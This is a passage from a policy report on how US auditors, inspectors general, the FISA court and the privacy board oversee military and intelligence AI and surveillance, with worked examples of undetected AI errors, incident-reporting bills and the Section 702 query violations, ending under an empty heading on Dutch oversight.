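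The process is slow in practice. GAO first sued an executive body in 2002, over records of Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force. The Congressional Research Service dates GAO's formal demand to July 2001, seven months before the suit. A judge dismissed the case in December 2002 because the comptroller general lacked standing. Congress strengthened the law in 2017 by stating explicitly that GAO may use lawsuits to obtain records.

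GAO has much less leverage over intelligence agencies. If the president designates activities as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, GAO cannot sue for records about them or subpoena a contractor for those records. An agency may still be required to give GAO the records, but GAO cannot force it to.

*Comptroller General Access to Intelligence Community Information* (2011), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), sets the working rules. It requires agencies to cooperate with GAO and bars them from refusing it categorically. But when GAO audits core intelligence work, agencies should generally withhold information within the remit of the congressional intelligence committees. Core work includes "intelligence analyses and analytical techniques", which could easily cover an AI tool that sifts intercepted messages. An agency might tell GAO how it trains the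 tool's users but withhold how often the tool misses a threat.

In testimony prepared for House appropriators, McClanahan recounts how these rules came about. Gene Dodaro, then the head of GAO, had told Congress that the agencies' resistance "has greatly impeded" GAO's work for the intelligence committees. Congress responded by asking the director of national intelligence, who was in charge of the resisting agencies, to write the rules.

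The barrier is partial. The Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency both answered the 2026 survey, perhaps because GAO asked how they managed AI rather than what intelligence it produced.

### The Pentagon's inspector general

The Pentagon's inspector general can open any audit or investigation of the department that he or she considers appropriate. The inspector general can subpoena witnesses outside the government but must use other procedures to question federal employees. The job also includes monitoring how the department responds to GAO's audits, so the inspector general could check next year whether the AI council has received its charter.

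These powers are weakest for some of the riskiest uses of AI. The U.S. Code's *Additional provisions with respect to the Inspector General* lets the secretary of defense stop the inspector general from starting or finishing an audit that requires access to sensitive operational plans, intelligence matters or certain other subjects, if the secretary determines that national security makes this necessary. An audit of how carefully analysts checked Maven's proposed targets in Iran would probably require access to both such plans and intelligence.

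There is a reasonable case for letting the secretary stop an audit, since an audit in the middle of a war could expose plans and distract the people carrying them out. The law also makes this power difficult to use in secret, because the inspector general must tell several congressional committees within 30 days, and the secretary then has 30 days to send them the reasons. However, the law does not give the committees a way to restart the audit.

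The inspector general's 2020 audit examined the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the predecessor of today's chief AI office, and the security of AI projects. It found that the centre had more to do on AI standards and that parts of the department and its contractors needed to put security controls in place, according to PubKGroup's *JAIC Has More Work To Do in Developing Artificial Intelligence Standards*. The findings are useful because an enemy who can alter a model's training data can also alter its behaviour. But like GAO's audit, they do not establish how accurate any military model is.

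Separate inspectors general watch the main intelligence agencies, and the secretary of defense's power to halt audits matters less to those outside the Pentagon.

### The dismissals of January 2025

On 24 January 2025, President Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general, including Robert Storch at the Pentagon. AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general* reports that all but two of the cabinet agencies with inspectors general lost theirs. CBS News reported that the dismissal emails cited only "changing priorities".

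The law required more than that. Trump had also removed inspectors general in his first term, giving little reason beyond a loss of confidence. Congress responded in 2022 by requiring "detailed and case-specific reasons" in addition to the 30 days' notice presidents already had to give it, according to Law & Crime. Storch and seven others sued in February 2025 (*Storch v. Hegseth*, Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse).

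In September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes found that Trump had broken the law but refused to reinstate the eight. According to FEDmanager's *Federal Judge Rules President Trump Violated Law in Firing Inspectors General*, she reasoned that the plaintiffs had not shown irreparable harm, that Trump could dismiss them again after giving Congress notice and a rationale, and that the Senate had already confirmed some of their successors. Mark Greenblatt, a dismissed inspector general who did not join the suit, said Reyes left open the larger constitutional question. He told Government Executive (2025) that he hoped the ruling would lead to better protections.

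The ruling leaves the notice requirement in place but makes it easy to ignore, because a president who skips the required 30-day wait and explanation may still be able to dismiss an inspector general immediately. There is no public evidence that the dismissals ended an audit of AI. But an inspector general deciding whether to examine a programme the president favours now has reason to worry about losing the job.

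### When an agency ignores a recommendation

GAO cannot order the Pentagon to follow its recommendations. If the department does not act on one, GAO lists it publicly as open and can raise it with Congress again. Intelligence agencies must send the relevant committees a written response within 60 days of a GAO report that makes recommendations about them, but they may use the response to explain why they disagree.

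The Pentagon's record on AI is mixed, but it did act on an earlier GAO audit that recommended a more complete AI strategy. The department included the principles of GAO's accountability framework in its 2023 strategy and accompanying guidance, and GAO accepted that this met the intent of its recommendation.

The Pentagon has had more difficulty with staffing. GAO (2023) found that it could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce or which posts needed AI skills, and made three recommendations. GAO's recommendations on the AI workforce and on cooperation between AI teams were still open in May 2026. The October audit found similar problems in the Responsible AI programme, and GAO suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out the earlier recommendations.

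The difference may be because adding principles to a strategy is easier than hiring specialists or making separate offices work together. If so, the Pentagon will probably issue the charter well before it hires the staff. Its agreement by email is weak evidence either way, because agreeing to recommendations requires no immediate action. It has also agreed to a GAO recommendation to collect lessons from its AI purchases systematically.

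Congress has stronger tools. It can write a recommendation into law, question officials in public or hold back money until the department complies. A law alone may not be enough, since the Pentagon appears to have missed the 2026 deadlines that Congress set for its new AI assessment bodies. Losing money is harder to ignore, so legislators could, for example, withhold part of the chief AI office's budget until it fills the seven empty posts, which they could verify without seeing classified information.

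## Reporting failures and near misses

Auditors can examine only the failures that someone has recorded. Accident rules already require the US armed forces to record many events that injure people or damage equipment, but an AI error that an operator catches in time may not be recorded outside the unit. In *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed For DOD* (2026), the law firm Wiley Rein wrote that no federal programme comprehensively monitored AI incidents. Between late May and mid-June 2026, members of Congress proposed three ways to collect reports about military AI.

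### Three proposals

A House subcommittee drafted section 1501 of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. Under this section, an official chosen by the secretary of defense would receive reports of incidents and vulnerabilities (weaknesses that could cause a failure later) and decide whether each one needs a response from the local unit, the programme or the whole department. For a department-wide problem, the Pentagon would have to write a corrective plan and confirm that any fixes were in place before forces continued using the system. This is close to a binding review, but it applies only if the official classifies the problem as department-wide.

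According to the Arms Control Association, the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft would create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The committee drew on Senator Mark Kelly's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), which also has a section on a repository. The finer details in the table come from Kelly's bill, and the committee may have changed them.

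Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, S. 4656, 2026), would put the duty to report on companies. The Pentagon would have to add a reporting clause to its new and existing AI contracts with suppliers of frontier models designated by the secretary. It would also have to publish guidance with examples of what to report.

| | House section 1501 | Senate repository | S. 4656 |
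|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Not specified; troops, civilian staff, contractors and subcontractors may report under protection | Not specified; the secretary would set procedures | Companies that supply frontier models |
| What counts | Unintended harm; operation outside approved limits; materially worse performance; behaviour that could foreseeably have caused significant harm; vulnerabilities | Failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, including wrong target selections that led to no attack | Theft of a model, foreign infiltration, supply-chain compromise, tampering, serious vulnerabilities and "materially concerning model behavior" |
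| Deadline | "Prompt" | None stated | 72 hours for theft, infiltration, supply-chain compromise or tampering; seven days for vulnerabilities or concerning behaviour |
| Recipient | An official whom the secretary designates | A central Pentagon repository | The under secretary for research and engineering; the secretary then informs other offices |
| What reaches Congress | An unclassified annual report from 2027 to 2031, with an optional classified annex | A classified briefing at least twice a year | Notice of each incident within seven days, then updates |

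S. 4656 has the firmest deadlines, though it sets none for any other incident the secretary wants reported. The House draft calls for prompt reporting but does not define "prompt", so a unit could take a month to file and still argue that it had been prompt. Wiley Rein also found it unclear who would have to report.

### A misidentified vehicle

Suppose an Army analyst uses a tool that proposes targets from drone video. The tool labels a crane lorry as a mobile missile launcher. The analyst checks a second image, sees the crane and rejects the proposal, and nobody is harmed.

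Most of the House definition would not cover this error, because it caused no harm and one mistake probably does not amount to materially worse performance. But the definition also covers an AI system that operates in a way that "could have resulted in significant unintended operational, safety, or security harm" under reasonably foreseeable circumstances. It is easy to foresee a tired analyst approving the target, so the error should count. The unit would have a weak case for excluding it on the grounds that the tool is supposed to make some mistakes and the analyst is there to catch them, because the definition depends on what could have happened and makes no exception for errors that a human stopped.

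The Senate repository fits the case best because it expressly covers near misses. Kelly's bill would require reports when AI selects a target contrary to the commander's intent or the rules of engagement, "regardless of whether engagement was ultimately executed". The unit could argue that a tool that only proposes targets has not "selected" one, but the bill also covers unintended or anomalous behaviour.

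The error would probably go unrecorded under S. 4656. One mistake within the tool's known error rate is unlikely to pose a "significant risk" to operations, and the supplier may never hear about a mistake on a classified network. The tool might not count as a frontier model either. If it did, the supplier would have a much stronger duty to report finding in its own tests that an update had made the tool confuse most crane lorries with launchers. Another part of the bill would require procedures for passing anomalous outputs up for human review, so the analyst's commander might learn of the mistake even if no central office did.

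The same bill would cover events that a repository of battlefield errors could miss, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior). A company may discover a theft months before any unit sees an effect. The proposals could therefore work together, with troops reporting what happens in use and suppliers reporting what they find in their own systems.

### What survived the 2027 negotiations

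It is unconfirmed whether either defence-bill scheme survived in the compromise text of 8 December. The procurement and research titles of the House of Representatives bill have no section named for AI incidents, but the House draft had put its programme in Title XV, on cyber matters. The research title kept several of the same subcommittee's other ideas, including regional test hubs, so negotiators clearly drew on the subcommittee's work, which makes the programme's survival plausible.

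S. 4656 was a separate bill with no known vote. Its reporting clause could have entered the defence bill during negotiations, though the Arms Control Association did not list it among the main sources of the Senate committee's draft. The deadlines in each scheme will have no legal force until that scheme becomes law.

### Why near misses matter

Near misses are more common than disasters, so they can reveal a fault sooner. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 target proposals, of which 1% are wrong, and analysts catch 95% of the mistakes. On average they catch 9.5 and miss 0.5. If a bad update then doubles the error rate, they catch an average of 19 mistakes in the next 1,000 proposals and miss one. A supervisor who counted the catches would have good reason to suspect the update, but one who counted only wrong strikes could easily attribute a single strike to bad luck.

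Aviation has used this reasoning for decades, and Kelly's bill would have the Pentagon model its repository on aviation safety reporting. US Air Force personnel can report hazards and their own mistakes through a programme that protects their identities. It is hard to say how many crashes such reporting has prevented, because aircraft and training also improved over the same period.

Aviation also shows that collecting near misses is not enough. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board then found that helicopters and airliners had come close to each other near the airport more than 15,000 times in roughly the previous three years. In 85 of those cases, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The data existed before the collision, but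 nobody had used them to move the helicopter route. *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the committee's version of the defence bill, has a section on carrying out the board's recommendations for the Pentagon.

### The Patriot shootings

Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. The Patriot system ran on conventional software, but its failures resemble those that people fear from AI. On 23 March a battery destroyed one of the aircraft, a British Tornado jet, as it came in to land in Kuwait. A British board of inquiry found that the system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The criteria for that classification covered missiles from all over the world, not only those Iraq was likely to have, and the descending Tornado fit the criteria. The jet did not answer the battery's electronic request to identify itself.

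The crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had focused on recognising threats in general and had taught them little about spotting false alarms. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew also had a poorer picture of the surrounding airspace.

Within days, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired a missile at the radar. Nobody was hurt. On 2 April, ten days after the Tornado was lost, Patriots shot down the US Navy F/A-18, which the system had mistaken for a ballistic missile. Commanders had received two warnings by then, but had little time in ten days of war to find the causes and retrain the crews.

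They could have acted on much earlier warnings. The Defense Science Board task force on the Patriot's performance noted that the equipment for telling friend from foe had worked poorly in many training exercises, and was puzzled that the problem had never received enough support for a lasting fix. A repository would have made those failures harder to overlook, but someone would still have needed the money and authority to correct them.

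The task force also noted that the Patriots had to distinguish a few enemy missiles from many friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while the Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles. With that much friendly traffic, even a very low misclassification rate was likely to endanger someone.

### Fear of punishment

The analyst who caught the mistake about the crane lorry has little to fear from reporting it. A report from an analyst who approved the target and noticed the mistake seconds before the strike would be more useful, but that analyst has much more to lose by making it.

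The House draft calls for "non-punitive reporting" and bars the Pentagon from retaliating against someone who reports in good faith "on the basis of that report alone". The word "alone" would still allow punishment if investigators find other evidence of misconduct. Wiley Rein warned that this protected contractors less than they might hope. It also thought that broad reporting rules might make companies hesitate to share unfinished models with the government. Kelly's bill would let operators raise concerns about a weapon's reliability or controls without fear of reprisal.

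Full immunity would be a mistake, because a report could then shield someone who had knowingly ignored the rules. The Air Force deals with this by running two investigations after serious crashes. Safety investigators can promise witnesses confidentiality, and commanders may not use those statements to discipline anyone. A separate accident investigation gathers its own evidence and normally produces a public report. AI incidents need a similar division, especially if civilians die, because a confidential safety inquiry would not tell their families who was responsible.

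### Classification and shared lessons

If a special operations unit uses the same model as the Army analyst, it needs to know about the crane lorry. But the Army's report may include the drone's location, the quality of its cameras and details of the operation, which the other unit may not have permission to see. An enemy who learned of the weakness could also disguise launchers as crane lorries, or park crane lorries where a mistaken strike would cause outrage.

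The Pentagon could share the lesson from a failure without describing the operation. A short alert warning that a particular version of the model confuses crane lorries with launchers would still be secret, but it would not need to mention where the drone was flying. The House draft would let the designated official issue alerts, and Kelly's bill would require the Pentagon to share appropriate findings across the department, but neither sets a deadline.

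The official would also need to know who else uses the model. The House subcommittee's draft also proposed a registry to track the versions, performance and security of models on the department's general AI platforms. Linking incident reports to that registry would speed up warnings, though the registry might not cover a model inside a separate weapon. Agencies outside the Pentagon, such as the CIA, could use the same commercial model and receive no warning, because neither scheme requires the Pentagon to share its findings with them.

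### Failures that nobody notices

Unnoticed errors also distort the count of near misses. If the analysts in the earlier example grew tired and caught 70% of the mistakes instead of 95%, they would report seven near misses per 1,000 proposals, down from 9.5. The tool would appear safer, even though the number of wrong targets that got through had risen from 0.5 to three.

Missed threats are harder still to count. When a tool fails to flag a real launcher, no alert appears for anyone to question.

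One remedy is for a second team to recheck a random sample of the tool's output, including vehicles it did not flag, without knowing what the first analyst decided. The reporting provisions in the House draft, Kelly's bill and S. 4656 do not require this. Kelly's bill would at least create an office to coordinate investigations of civilian harm, and those investigations could uncover errors that nobody in the unit had noticed.

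Too many reports can also hide a serious problem. Wiley Rein called the House definitions "incredibly broad", and a heavily used targeting tool could generate reports every day. The Pentagon could log routine mistakes automatically and require written reports only for new kinds of error or a sudden rise in familiar ones.

### Raising a concern inside an intelligence agency

Managers keep some failures hidden. An intelligence analyst who suspects this can report it to a supervisor, an agency lawyer, a privacy and civil liberties officer or an inspector general. Until June 2026, the Biden framework also required agencies to provide a protected channel for concerns about AI.

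The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 lets intelligence employees and contractors lawfully bring classified complaints to Congress. They first take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible. If it does, the head of the agency has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. If the inspector general rejects it, the employee or contractor can still go to the committees, but must first notify the agency head through the inspector general and follow instructions for contacting the committees securely.

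An urgent concern can be a serious or flagrant problem, a violation of law, a false statement to Congress or a reprisal against someone who reported one of these, but not a disagreement about policy. The single misidentified lorry would almost certainly not qualify. An analyst's complaint that the agency had adopted the tool too early might not qualify either, because officials could call it a policy dispute. The analyst would have a much stronger case if a manager had deleted error reports before telling a committee that the tool was accurate.

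The process can break down even when the inspector general supports the complaint. In August 2019 an intelligence officer filed a complaint about President Trump's phone call with Ukraine's president. The intelligence community's inspector general found it credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence withheld it after Justice Department lawyers concluded that it did not meet the legal definition of an urgent concern. The congressional intelligence committees received it about six weeks after it was filed, though the law allows three. Congress has since given that inspector general the sole authority to decide what counts as urgent.

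The law also forbids agencies to punish people for lawful disclosures, including by revoking their security clearances. But enforcement mostly stays inside the executive branch. Intelligence employees generally cannot use the appeals board and courts that protect other federal whistleblowers. They can ask a panel of inspectors general to review a reprisal claim, but the panel can only recommend a remedy to the agency head. The dismissals of inspectors general in January 2025 gave potential whistleblowers another reason to doubt that the people handling their complaints could protect them.

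These protections do not cover giving classified evidence to a journalist, which can be a crime even if the evidence reveals a dangerous fault. If the inspector general and the committees both ignore an analyst's complaint, the analyst still has no lawful way to make the classified details public.

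## Surveillance AI, the surveillance court and the US privacy board

The surveillance programme under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) has had regular outside review for 18 years, probably the longest ongoing review of any secret and largely automated American system. Congress added Section 702 in 2008, allowing intelligence agencies to obtain foreigners' messages from American companies without a separate court order for each target. In exchange, judges review the programme's rules every year, and government lawyers check whether analysts follow them. The statute lapsed in June 2026, but the programme and its oversight can continue until March 2027.

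An agency chooses a foreigner abroad who is likely to have useful intelligence, and an email provider must then hand over that person's messages. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports 349,823 targets in 2025. The agencies may not target Americans or anyone inside the United States, but they do collect whatever Americans write to a target. An analyst can later search the stored messages for an American's name, phone number or email address. These searches, which officials call "US person queries", have caused most of the programme's known violations.

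### The yearly cycle

The cycle starts with the attorney general and the director of national intelligence. They certify to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, whose judges work mostly in secret, what kinds of intelligence the agencies will collect. There are currently four certifications, covering foreign governments, terrorism, weapons proliferation and drug trafficking. PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), by the staff of a small federal watchdog called the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, describes the three sets of rules that go with them:

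- **Targeting procedures** are meant to ensure that agencies target only foreigners abroad.
- **Minimisation procedures** limit how agencies keep and share information about Americans.
- **Querying procedures** govern searches of the stored messages. An analyst must be looking for foreign intelligence, have specific facts suggesting that the search will find some, and design the search to avoid retrieving unrelated material.

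The court then decides whether the rules comply with the statute and with the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches. It also considers how well each agency followed the previous rules. Since 2024 it has had to hear from an amicus curiae, an outside adviser who can challenge the government's arguments. The review is binding because the court can approve the programme for up to a year or require changes.

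The FBI, which can search messages from only about 3% of targets, faces the most intensive checks during the year. A supervisor or lawyer must approve each US person query in advance. FBI auditors check it afterwards, and Justice Department lawyers check it again within 180 days. The Justice Department lawyers see the search term, the date, the analyst's name and the written reason for the search. They and the intelligence director's office also review samples of the FBI's other queries and assess all the agencies' compliance twice a year.

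The Justice Department reports every improper FBI query to the court and Congress, according to *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), a government fact sheet. Congress also receives regular compliance reports, and some of its members and staff may attend the court's proceedings, though current procedures limit their attendance.

### Improper searches and the reforms

Reviewers found few serious problems at the FBI in the first years. From about 2016 they found a sharp rise in improper queries, which staff often ran because they misunderstood the rules. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025) attributes many of these to "batch jobs", which run a long list of search terms at once, so a single mistake could produce thousands of violations. In March 2017, for example, the FBI ran more than 70,000 queries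 connected with security checks on people who needed access to its buildings, according to the encyclopedia article *FBI Section 702 query violations*.

In 2018 the court ruled that the FBI's querying procedures, as the bureau applied them, violated section 702 and the Fourth Amendment. The FBI began requiring written reasons for US person queries in 2019, but serious violations continued. The encyclopedia article reports that there were more than 278,000 improper queries in all and that the problem was worst in late 2020 and early 2021. The searches covered protesters, members of Congress and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, according to *FISA Section 702* (2026), a briefing by the Brennan Center, a legal institute that wants tighter limits on surveillance.

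In 2021 and 2022 the FBI made more effective changes. It required advance approval for sensitive searches and made analysts opt in to searching section 702 data. An internal audit then found that 96% of queries followed the rules, which HSToday described as a 14% improvement on an audit from before the reforms. In 2023 the FBI introduced penalties for repeated carelessness. Congress wrote many of these measures into law in April 2024 and added new ones, including a Justice Department audit of every US person query.

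The number of US person queries run by the FBI also fell sharply, from 119,383 in 2022 to 57,094 in 2023 and 5,518 in 2024. It rose to 7,413 in 2025, according to an FBI letter to Congress cited in Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans' data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026). The government's fact sheet gives a compliance rate of 98.9%. At that rate, about 80 of the 2025 queries would have broken the rules.

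This is strong evidence that persistent review can change an agency's behaviour, although the change took years. The court had the power to withhold approval, yet widespread violations continued for more than two years after its 2018 ruling. The inspector general credited oversight with exposing the problem, but had only one year of data since the 2024 law and would not conclude that it was over. The FBI's internal audit office had been short of staff since it opened in 2020, with more than a dozen vacancies.

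A drop in searches can mean that analysts are skipping useful ones. The privacy board's staff reported that paperwork, repeated audits and fear of punishment might have discouraged some useful searches. FBI and Justice Department witnesses told the inspector general that analysts could miss threats as a result. Skipped searches are harder to audit than improper ones, because a search that an anxious analyst decided not to run leaves no record.

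### A search tool that escaped the count

The figures also leave out some searches. From 2014 an FBI system had a "participants filter", which let analysts pick a person from a list of those who had communicated with targets and read that person's messages. Analysts used the filter after running an ordinary query. The FBI treated this as sorting results they already had, so it did not record each use, ask for a reason or require approval.

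Justice Department reviewers questioned the filter in August 2024 during a visit to a field office. Six months later, they concluded that each use ran a new query, because the software searched again with the selected person's account as the search term. The FBI switched the filter off, rebuilt it so that each search would be recorded and justified, and restored it.

The privacy board's staff thought the risk to privacy was probably minimal, since the filter almost always returned part of what the first query had found. The Brennan Center objects that nobody can know how often analysts used the filter to look for Americans, so the 2024 count is incomplete and the compliance rate is unreliable. Both points have merit. The filter seldom gave analysts access to new messages, but it could make one American's messages much easier to find among thousands.

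On 17 March 2026 the surveillance court approved the programme for another year but objected to filtering tools. The Brennan Center cites press reports that the FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the CIA all used them. *Senators* (2026), VPNLab's summary of reporting by WIRED, adds that the court ordered the agencies to rebuild the tools and that the Justice Department is appealing parts of the ruling.

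The ruling is still secret. The intelligence director's office released the court's March 2025 opinion after about six months (ODNI, 2025). The government was supposed to release this ruling within 180 days, but the deadline passed on 13 September 2026, and EPIC sued for a copy on 24 November. Until the ruling is released, the public cannot judge whether the agencies evaded the rules or reasonably disagreed with the court about what counts as a search.

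### The programme after its statute lapsed

Congress had renewed section 702 until April 2026. It could not agree on another long renewal, and on 30 April it passed a 45-day extension, as The Intercept (2026) reported. The House rejected a further extension on 11 June, according to EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026), and the statute lapsed the next day.

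Collection continued. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing court approvals remain valid until they expire. Companies must still comply, and the court still supervises the programme. The latest approval dates from 17 March 2026, so the authority runs until March 2027.

After that, unless Congress acts, the government will generally need a court order for each target, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent. It could hardly obtain 350,000 such orders. In June two Republican committee chairs, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, suggested that officials draft an executive order to fill the gap if necessary. Surveillance under such an order would probably not be subject to the court's yearly review, so letting the statute lapse could reduce oversight more than it reduces surveillance.

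Two senior Democrats, Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, support renewal, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) described a plan to attach renewal to the annual defence bill. It is unconfirmed whether the compromise text of 8 December includes it.

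The main dispute is whether agents should need a warrant before searching for an American's messages. A judge would then decide before the search, whereas today's audits come afterwards. Officials value quick searches, and the privacy board's staff reported that searches for Americans' messages had helped avert threats to life and infrastructure. A warrant rule would not affect searches for foreigners' messages.

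### What the cycle does not reveal about AI

The participants filter was ordinary software, but AI will make the question it raises harder to answer. Suppose an analyst asks a language model to summarise a foreign target's week, and the summary mentions that the target often writes to a named doctor in Ohio. The analyst never typed the doctor's name, so the log might show only a search about a foreigner.

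The Justice Department's reasoning about the filter suggests that the answer depends on how the model works. A model that only reads messages the analyst has already retrieved may not be running a new query, but one that searches the database for the doctor's name in the background probably is. An AI agent could run dozens of such searches to answer one question, and each might need a reason and a supervisor's approval. The FBI could block the agent from searching for Americans or make it stop and ask, but someone would have to notice the need before the software went into use, and with the filter it took ten years for anyone to notice.

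Auditors also learn little about accuracy from the yearly review. For example, a query might return 2,000 messages, which a model ranks before the analyst reads the top 50. If 20 messages matter and the model ranks only 12 of them in the top 50, the analyst misses eight. The auditors see one query with a valid reason, the same record they would see if the model had ranked all 20 in the top 50.

The three sets of rules also do not deal directly with a summary that confuses two people of the same name. Minimisation procedures limit who can receive information about an American, but information can satisfy those limits and still be wrong. To find such an error, an auditor would have to compare the summary with the original messages, which takes much longer than reading a log. The court might not learn of the problem, since it depends heavily on what the agencies tell it. Officials have misinformed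 it before because they misunderstood the NSA's tools.

The court can still examine a new automated use before it starts. In October 2021 the government proposed that the NSA check foreigners applying to travel to the United States against section 702 data for links to terrorism. The court approved this in April 2023, after considering whether the checks were lawful and reasonable and limited the sharing of Americans' information. A year later the government obtained approval to look for links to drug trafficking as well.

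Those 18 months of pre-deployment review covered important legal questions, but the questions listed by the privacy board's staff do not include how often the checks wrongly connect an innocent applicant with a terrorist. The State Department and the Department of Homeland Security may catch some errors, because they decide whether to admit the people the NSA flags.

### Performance tracking under the 2026 defence act

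Congress addressed this gap separately in the 2026 defence act. Sections 6602 and 6603 require intelligence agencies to track the performance and lawfulness of their AI, and the sections also provide for testing standards. Because these duties are in a statute, they outlasted the Biden framework.

To check the model that ranks messages, an agency could have a second analyst read a random sample of the low-ranked ones and count how many mattered. If the analyst read 200 of the 1,950 unread messages and found one that mattered, the agency would estimate that the model had missed about ten. That estimate would be rough, so the agency would need to repeat the check across many searches. It could also repeat the check after each update to see whether the model had become worse.

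Lawfulness is harder to measure with a count. The FBI could have carefully tracked use of the participants filter for a decade and reported no violations, because it did not believe that the filter ran queries. An agency's records will tend to reflect its own interpretation of the law, so they would be more useful if someone outside the agency could inspect them.

### The privacy board's powers and past work

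The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is, on paper, the federal body best suited to do this. Created in 2007, it is independent of the agencies it reviews, and one party can hold at most three of its five seats. Its job is to weigh the government's counterterrorism programmes against privacy and civil liberties. It can examine military and civilian programmes but not covert operations.

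The board has broad access to information. It can see agencies' documents, including classified ones, interview their staff, and take disputes to the head of the agency. It can also seek a subpoena through the attorney general for material held by a private company, such as an AI supplier. The 2024 proposal in Just Security notes that the board had not complained of access problems in its reports. But the board can only advise, so an agency may reject its findings and carry on as before.

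The board's advice has sometimes influenced policy. In 2014 it recommended ending the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records, and Congress banned the practice the following year. Its 2014 and 2023 reports on section 702 gave the public the fullest unclassified accounts of the programme. In the 2023 report, the three Democratic members wanted a judge to approve searches for Americans' messages, but the two Republicans disagreed.

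The board's work has had less public effect when it stayed secret. The board reviewed XKeyscore, an NSA tool for searching intercepted data, but critics, including a board member, faulted it for not seeking to declassify the report. That review was probably the closest the board has come to the problems AI raises for analysts, and the public learned little from it.

By 2024 the board had published eight reports on counterterrorism programmes and four follow-up assessments, fewer than one publication a year. The chair is its only full-time member. At the end of 2023 it had 25 staff, one of whom it identified as a technologist. Its budget that year was $12.3 million, compared with $214.9 million for the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security.

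### A board without a quorum

In January 2025 President Trump removed the board's three Democratic members. Two of them, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. The law gives members six-year terms but does not expressly require a president to have a reason for removing them. The case therefore depends on whether Congress implied such a limit by making the board independent, and whether the Constitution allows one.

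District Judge Reggie Walton ruled for the two members in May 2025, but an appeals court put that ruling on hold in July. The case was apparently still undecided in mid-November 2026, when James (2026) wrote in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* that it could affect other agencies too.

The privacy board needs three members for a quorum. In April 2026 it had one, Beth Williams, a Republican, and it is unclear whether anyone has joined since. Its staff could still publish a report on section 702 that month because a board with a quorum had approved the project in December 2024 and an October 2024 policy allowed publication. The report states that no board with a quorum voted on it.

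The board is still doing some work, since its staff had access to classified material and gave Congress a longer secret version of the report. But a new inquiry into intelligence agencies' AI would have a much weaker basis without a quorum to authorise it. The 2026 report concludes that the programme is valuable and has robust protections, but it includes no dissenting member's account to compare with that conclusion. Disagreement between members helped readers test the 2023 report.

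### The proposal for an AI overseer

The Just Security proposal would have Congress either expand the privacy board or create a stronger body like it. Either body would oversee all AI in national security systems, from the decision to use a system through later changes to it. It could recommend that an agency stop using a system whose risks to rights were too great. Agencies would have to notify it of existing and planned systems, and it could examine training data, test results and models.

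Such a body could connect the legal and technical reviews of the model that ranks intercepted messages, which are now separate. Its lawyers could assess whether the model's background searches count as queries, while its engineers measured how many important messages the model missed. The body could also compare the NSA's model with the CIA's, which an inspector general inside one agency would struggle to do.

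The proposal acknowledges that the present board could not do this. Its counterterrorism mandate might not cover AI that agencies use to monitor protesters or look for foreign spies, and its public reports had not focused on discrimination. The proposal would give the board an explicit civil rights mandate, full-time members, higher pay for technical staff and a committee of outside experts.

Even a much larger board would have to pick the most dangerous uses of AI, inspect samples and rely on the agencies' own tracking for the rest. The Pentagon alone has reported hundreds of AI use cases. Justice Department lawyers can check every FBI query about an American because there are only a few thousand a year and each leaves a short record, but no board could read every summary that a widely used model writes.

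The board's mandate could also be too broad for its expertise. Experts in privacy law are well placed to judge a watchlist or a message filter, but they may know little about how a drone recognises a missile launcher. Congress could hire weapons specialists for the board, or limit it to intelligence and domestic surveillance and leave weapons to other reviewers. The narrower mandate would be easier to staff, but some systems, such as a tool that uses intercepted calls to propose targets, would fall under both the board and the weapons reviewers.

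The proposal predates the dismissals of 2025, which exposed a weakness that more money cannot fix. A president who dislikes the board's findings can leave its seats empty, even if the courts protect its members from dismissal. Congress could let the staff open inquiries without a quorum, or let members stay until the Senate confirms their successors. Either change would make it harder to shut down the board by leaving seats empty, but the staff would still need agencies to cooperate with a board whose seats the president had chosen not to fill.

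## Independent supervisors in the Netherlands and Canada

The US privacy board can only advise agencies, but Dutch law lets an outside body stop an intelligence operation before it starts. The Netherlands has two intelligence services, the civilian AIVD and the military MIVD. Since 2018, the Intelligence and Security Services Act 2017 has divided oversight of them between two independent bodies. The TIB (Investigatory Powers Commission) decides in advance whether the services may use intrusive powers such as hacking and phone tapping. The CTIVD (Review Committee on the Intelligence and Security Services) inspects operations while they are under way and after they end.

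### Approval before an operation

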